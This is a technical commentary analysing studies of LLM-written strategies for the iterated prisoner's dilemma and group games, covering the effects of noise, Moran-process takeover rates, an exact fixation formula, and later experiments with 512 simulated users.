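Under Default, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs earn 2.62 against each other and Claude's earn 2.07. For comparison, two copies of tit for tat average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 over a long match with noise, because the four possible outcomes of a round become equally common. An accidental defection starts the alternating pattern described at the beginning of this section, and another accident can turn that into mutual defection or back into cooperation. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that two copies of tit for tat also score poorly when players take turns, because neither corrects mistakes.

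By this benchmark, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs recover from accidents better than tit for tat does, and Claude's Default programs recover worse.

Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's scores of around 2 that both players defect in about half of all rounds. That is too high. Let *d* be the share of rounds in which both defect and *m* the share in which only one does. The average payoff for the pair is 3 − 2*d* − *m*/2, so a payoff of 2.07 gives

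*d* = 0.465 − *m*/4.

Mutual defection (*d*) could be close to half of all rounds only if the two programs' moves almost never differed (*m* near zero), and noise rules that out. Even if their intended moves always matched, accidents would make their actual moves differ in 18% of rounds. So *d* is at most 42%, and it could be as low as 31% if the intended moves were often opposite. Both intended moves may have been defection in anywhere from 30% to 51% of rounds. The broader point still holds, because Claude's cooperative Default programs clearly did poorly with noise.

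With noise, aggression is no longer the best response to itself for either model. Willis and colleagues report that the other attitudes dominate it under every prompt style, which is correct except that under Prose, Claude's aggressive and cooperative programs tie at 2.19 against aggressive opponents. But the margins are often tiny. Against a cooperative opponent, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default programs earn 0.45 points a round less than its cooperative ones, half the gap without noise. With Claude's Refine programs, the difference is only 0.03. Some of the narrowing is automatic, since noise reduces the gap between full cooperation and full defection from 2 points to 1.6.

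Noise also makes the opening move matter less. Without noise, each player averages 3 points a round when two copies of tit for tat meet, 1 point when both players use a version that opens with defection, and 2.5 points when one of each meet. With 10% noise, the average is about 2.25 in all three pairings, because accidental moves soon remove the effect of the opening move.

With noise, Claude's Prose programs earned between 2.19 and 2.53 in every pairing. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude had difficulty understanding intentions in this setting. But the scores may be close because the programs differ mainly in how they open, and such programs would converge under noise even if Claude understood the intentions. Claude's cooperative Prose programs earned 2.51 against each other, well above tit for tat's 2.25, which supports the researchers' other suggestion, that real-world stories helped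 Claude allow for accidents.

The two tables may also cover different programs. Zúñiga Bolívar, who followed the 2025 protocol, mentions separate "noise-aware" sets of programs, but Willis and colleagues describe only one set. If Willis and colleagues also had the models write new programs for the noisy game, the differences between the tables reflect those programs as well as the noise.

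## Which attitude takes over a population

An attitude's score depends on its opponents, and therefore on how common each attitude is. Willis and colleagues used a Moran process to simulate how a mix of users might shift as successful approaches spread. The statistician Patrick Moran introduced this process in 1958 to study genes in small populations.

### The process step by step

The population has 12 players, all of them attitude-agents, which draw a new program for every match. The simulation repeats these steps:

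1. Every player plays a match against each of the other 11. Its fitness is its total payoff.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
3. It picks one player to remove, with the same probability for all 12, and the copy takes the empty place.
4. If all 12 players now have the same attitude, that attitude has taken over and the run ends.

The *Moran Process* page of the Axelrod-Python documentation describes the same steps. There is no mutation, so an attitude that dies out cannot return. In the one run that the 2025 paper plots, the neutral players disappeared first and the aggressive ones took over after 29 steps.

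In the simulation, a copy of an agent inherits its attitude but not its specific program. Willis and colleagues chose this design to compare attitudes rather than find the best programs within each set. Real users might copy a particular program that did well, so an unusually effective aggressive program could spread in a way that the simulation rules out.

Selection in the process is weak, so chance has a large influence on any single run. For example, when ChatGPT-4o's Default programs play without noise, with four players of each attitude, aggressive players earn the least, but the simulation still copies one of them in about 30% of first steps and removes one of them in 33%.

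### How often aggression took over

For each model, prompt style and noise setting, the researchers ran the process 100 times from an even start (four players of each attitude) and 100 times from an aggressive majority (eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude). The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over.

| Model | Prompt | Even start, no noise | Even start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
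| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| | Refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| | Prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| | Refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| | Prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |
| **Neutral baseline** | | **33** | **33** | **67** | **67** |

The neutral baseline is an attitude's chance of taking over the population if payoffs made no difference. Each of the 12 players would then be equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole final population, so an attitude's chance would equal its starting share. If aggressive players start in the majority and take over only 50% of the time, selection worked against aggression, because their starting share was above 50%.

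With 100 runs, sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way. By that standard, aggression is clearly above the baseline in none of the 24 conditions and clearly below it in 16. The highest figure relative to its baseline is 37%, for Claude's Refine programs with noise, and that is well within the error. (One row of the original table contains a mistake. The three attitudes' shares for ChatGPT-4o's Default programs, from an aggressive majority without noise, are 66%, 19% and 17%, which add up to 102%.)

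Willis and colleagues conclude that aggression is at a disadvantage in most scenarios, and these numbers support that conclusion. They also warn of a "significant risk" that aggressive agents will take over with ChatGPT-4o's Refine programs, particularly when those agents start as the majority. Most of that risk comes from the makeup of the starting population.

### Calculating the chance of takeover

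When there are only two types of player, simulation is unnecessary. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive an exact formula. The cooperative and neutral programs have nearly the same payoffs, so merging them into one type loses little. For ChatGPT-4o's Default programs without noise, the average payoffs are then:

| | Against aggressive | Against others |
| --- | --- | --- |
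| **Aggressive earns** | 1.81 | 2.18 |
| **Others earn** | 1.55 | 2.99 |

Suppose that *j* of the 12 players are aggressive. An aggressive player meets *j* − 1 aggressive opponents and 12 − *j* others, while a non-aggressive player meets *j* aggressive opponents and 11 − *j* others. Their average payoffs are therefore

*A*ⱼ = [1.81(*j* − 1) + 2.18(12 − *j*)] / 11

*B*ⱼ = [1.55*j* + 2.99(11 − *j*)] / 11.

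In one step, the number of aggressive players rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. It rises if the simulation copies an aggressive player and removes another kind, which has a probability proportional to *j* × *A*ⱼ × (12 − *j*). It falls with a probability proportional to (12 − *j*) × *B*ⱼ × *j*. The head counts cancel, so a fall is *B*ⱼ/*A*ⱼ times as likely as a rise. Call this ratio γⱼ, and let *P*ₖ = γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₖ. Starting from *i* aggressive players, the chance of an aggressive takeover is

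(1 + *P*₁ + … + *P*ᵢ₋₁) / (1 + *P*₁ + … + *P*₁₁).

If the payoffs are always equal, every term is 1 and the formula gives *i*/12, the neutral baseline. With the payoffs above, it gives 21% from four aggressive players and 61% from eight. The simulations gave 14% and 66%, both within sampling error. The formula does about as well in four other cases:

| Programs | From 4 aggressive: formula | From 4 aggressive: simulation | From 8 aggressive: formula | From 8 aggressive: simulation |
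| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o Default, no noise | 21% | 14% | 61% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o Default, noise | 20% | 16% | 52% | 59% |
| Claude Default, no noise | 5% | 4% | 36% | 36% |
| Claude Refine, no noise | 16% | 16% | 47% | 50% |
| Claude Refine, noise | 30% | 37% | 64% | 60% |

So in these cases the average payoffs explain the takeover results almost completely, and the simulations add little beyond them.

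### What evolutionary stability means here

Willis and colleagues call ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default attitude evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly all agents use it, it earns more than any rare newcomer. This is correct because aggression is the best response to itself among these programs. But the other attitudes are stable against aggression in the same sense, since they earn 2.99 among themselves while an aggressive newcomer earns only 2.18. Aggression therefore has the advantage only when enough of the population already uses it.

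The tipping point is about eight aggressive players out of 12, where both types earn 1.94 points a round. Aggressive players earn less than the others below that number and more above it.

The researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They noticed that the takeover rate of 66% matched the starting share of two-thirds, inferred that aggression had no advantage or disadvantage at that share, and expected it to have an advantage in any larger majority. However, the chance of takeover depends on the payoffs at every population mix a run might pass through, not only at the start. The formula gives nine aggressive players a 72% chance of taking over, still below their baseline of 75%. With ten or eleven, the chance is almost exactly the baseline.

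The tipping point also depends on the population's small size. Players never meet themselves, so an aggressive player has one more non-aggressive opponent than a non-aggressive player does, which matters when each player has only 11 opponents. In a very large population, the tipping point would be 76% aggressive. With the same payoffs and 120 players, a two-thirds aggressive majority would take over only about 27% of the time.

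Claude's aggressive Default programs are also evolutionarily stable, but they earn more than the alternatives only when at least 11 of the 12 players are aggressive. Even then, a single non-aggressive player has a 16% chance of taking over, almost twice the 8% it would have by luck alone. It earns slightly less than the others at first, but if it is copied once by chance, it and its copy both earn more than the aggressive players.

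### Whether noise hides aggression

Noise increased the share of takeovers by the aggressive attitude in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Averaged over models and prompts, that share rose from 13% to 23% when the population started evenly split between attitudes, and from 46% to 57% when it started with an aggressive majority.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression. A player who breaks a run of cooperation must have meant to if there is no noise, but with noise it could be an accident. The opponent then has less reason to retaliate, so an aggressive program might be able to defect more often without retaliation.

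Noise barely changed aggressive programs' average lead over cooperative and neutral opponents, which was 0.19 points a round without noise and 0.20 with it. If masking were the main cause, the lead should have grown more. The strongest evidence for masking comes from ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Prose programs, whose lead over cooperative opponents grew from 0.21 to 0.44 with noise.

A simpler explanation is that noise made cooperation less rewarding. Claude's Refine programs had the largest increase from an even start, from 16% to 37%. With noise, their aggressive programs earned slightly less against the other attitudes (2.07 points a round, down from 2.11) and slightly more against each other (1.95, up from 1.87), but the cooperative and neutral programs' average payoff among themselves fell from 2.68 to 2.14. Because all the programs then earned about 2 points a round, selection was weak and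 the results moved towards the neutral baseline.

The only decrease, from 66% to 59% for ChatGPT-4o's Default programs, is too small to distinguish from chance, but the formula also gives a decrease. With noise, these aggressive programs no longer do best against other aggressive programs, so being in a large majority no longer gives them an advantage.

### A takeover by label

The simulation classifies takeovers by the attitude in the prompt, regardless of how the programs behave, so judging how bad a takeover would be also requires knowing the resulting population's payoff. Without noise, a population of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Refine programs still earns 2.20 points a round, because the programs cooperate about half the time. With noise, a population of Claude's aggressive Prose programs earns 2.19, more than the 2.07 earned by a population of its cooperative Default programs.

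### Hundreds of users in larger groups

In the 2026 follow-up, Willis and colleagues measure that payoff directly. They simulate 512 users, who each choose a model and either a collective or a selfish prompt. They sort these users at random into groups of 4 or 64 to play one of three games.

The games differ in how selfishness causes harm:

- In the public goods game, a player can keep 1 point or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
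- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute keep an extra point either way.
- In the common pool game, the stock recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, and each player earns 2 points in every round. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, each earns 4 points and the stock is gone for good.

After playing, a user compares payoffs with another user and may copy that user's model and prompt. The probability of copying is

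1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff))),

where β sets the strength of selection. When β is 1, the main setting, a user copies a peer who is 1 point ahead 73% of the time and a peer who is 1 point behind 27% of the time. Traulsen and Hauert call this the Fermi process, after a function from statistical physics. It depends on the difference between payoffs, while the Moran process in the 2025 study depends on their ratio. That is an advantage, because adding 10 points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma would leave the players' incentives unchanged but would almost eliminate selection in the Moran process.

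Users also sometimes switch at random. This mutation keeps any choice from disappearing permanently, so Willis et al. report each choice's average share of the population instead of which one takes over. They also report welfare efficiency, which is 0% at the lowest possible average payoff and 100% at the highest.

The first version of the follow-up, from February 2026, used six models instead of three and called the selfish attitude "exploitative". It also had a harsher update rule, under which the 64 highest scorers kept their choices and everyone else copied users with probability proportional to payoff, with a 10% chance of mutation.

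| Game | Groups of 4: first version | Groups of 4: current version | Groups of 64: first version | Groups of 64: current version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 20% | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 52% | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Common pool | 73% | 91% | 5% | 15% |

Large groups still did badly under all these changes. The 23% for the collective risk game amounts to complete failure, because a group of 64 has a welfare efficiency of about 24% if nobody contributes. That figure is above zero because the bottom of the scale is a group where almost half the players contribute and still miss the target.

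Selfish prompts dominate in groups of 64 in both versions, partly because cooperating is less rewarding in larger groups. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets 2/*n* back in a group of *n*, a net loss of half a point in a group of 4 and 0.97 points in a group of 64. Retaliation also works less well than in a two-player match, because it hurts the whole group instead of just the player who defected. And in a group of 64, one player's defection hardly changes the number of cooperators that the others see.

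The current version also tests different strengths of selection (β), and welfare efficiency in groups of 64 stays low at all of them. It is between 19% and 26% with β at 0.25, and between 1% and 24% with β at 4.

The results for small groups changed more between versions of the paper. In the first version, exploitative prompts won all 100 simulations of the public goods game in groups of 4, and welfare efficiency was 20%. In the current version, welfare efficiency is 65%, although stronger selection (β = 4) lowers it to 49%. The models, prompt wording and update rule also changed, so comparing the versions does not show which change raised efficiency.

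In the first version, Claude Haiku 4.5 with an exploitative prompt also won every simulation of the public goods game, and all but two in the common pool game with groups of 64. Willis and colleagues warned that a model could succeed commercially because it was good at exploiting others. The current version still includes Claude Haiku 4.5, but it no longer usually wins. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish prompt made up 66% of users in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game, again in groups of 64. These figures come from a variant where each user plays 16 games per generation instead of 4, which gave nearly the same results as the main experiment. A model's success therefore depends on which competitors are in the simulation.

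In the first version, the common pool game with groups of 4 was the only setting where collective prompts won. The researchers attributed this partly to group selection, in which some small groups happen to consist entirely of collective users, do very well, and attract imitators. If half the users were collective, one in 16 random groups of 4 would be entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 would. The variant with 16 games per generation makes it harder for a collective user to meet only other collective users. The results barely changed, so cooperation in the current version probably doesn't depend on these chance groupings.

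When selection in the same game is stronger (β = 4), collective prompts fall to 12% of the population, but welfare efficiency is still 94%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a selfish prompt makes up 87% of users, and its programs cooperate enough in small groups to keep the stock healthy.
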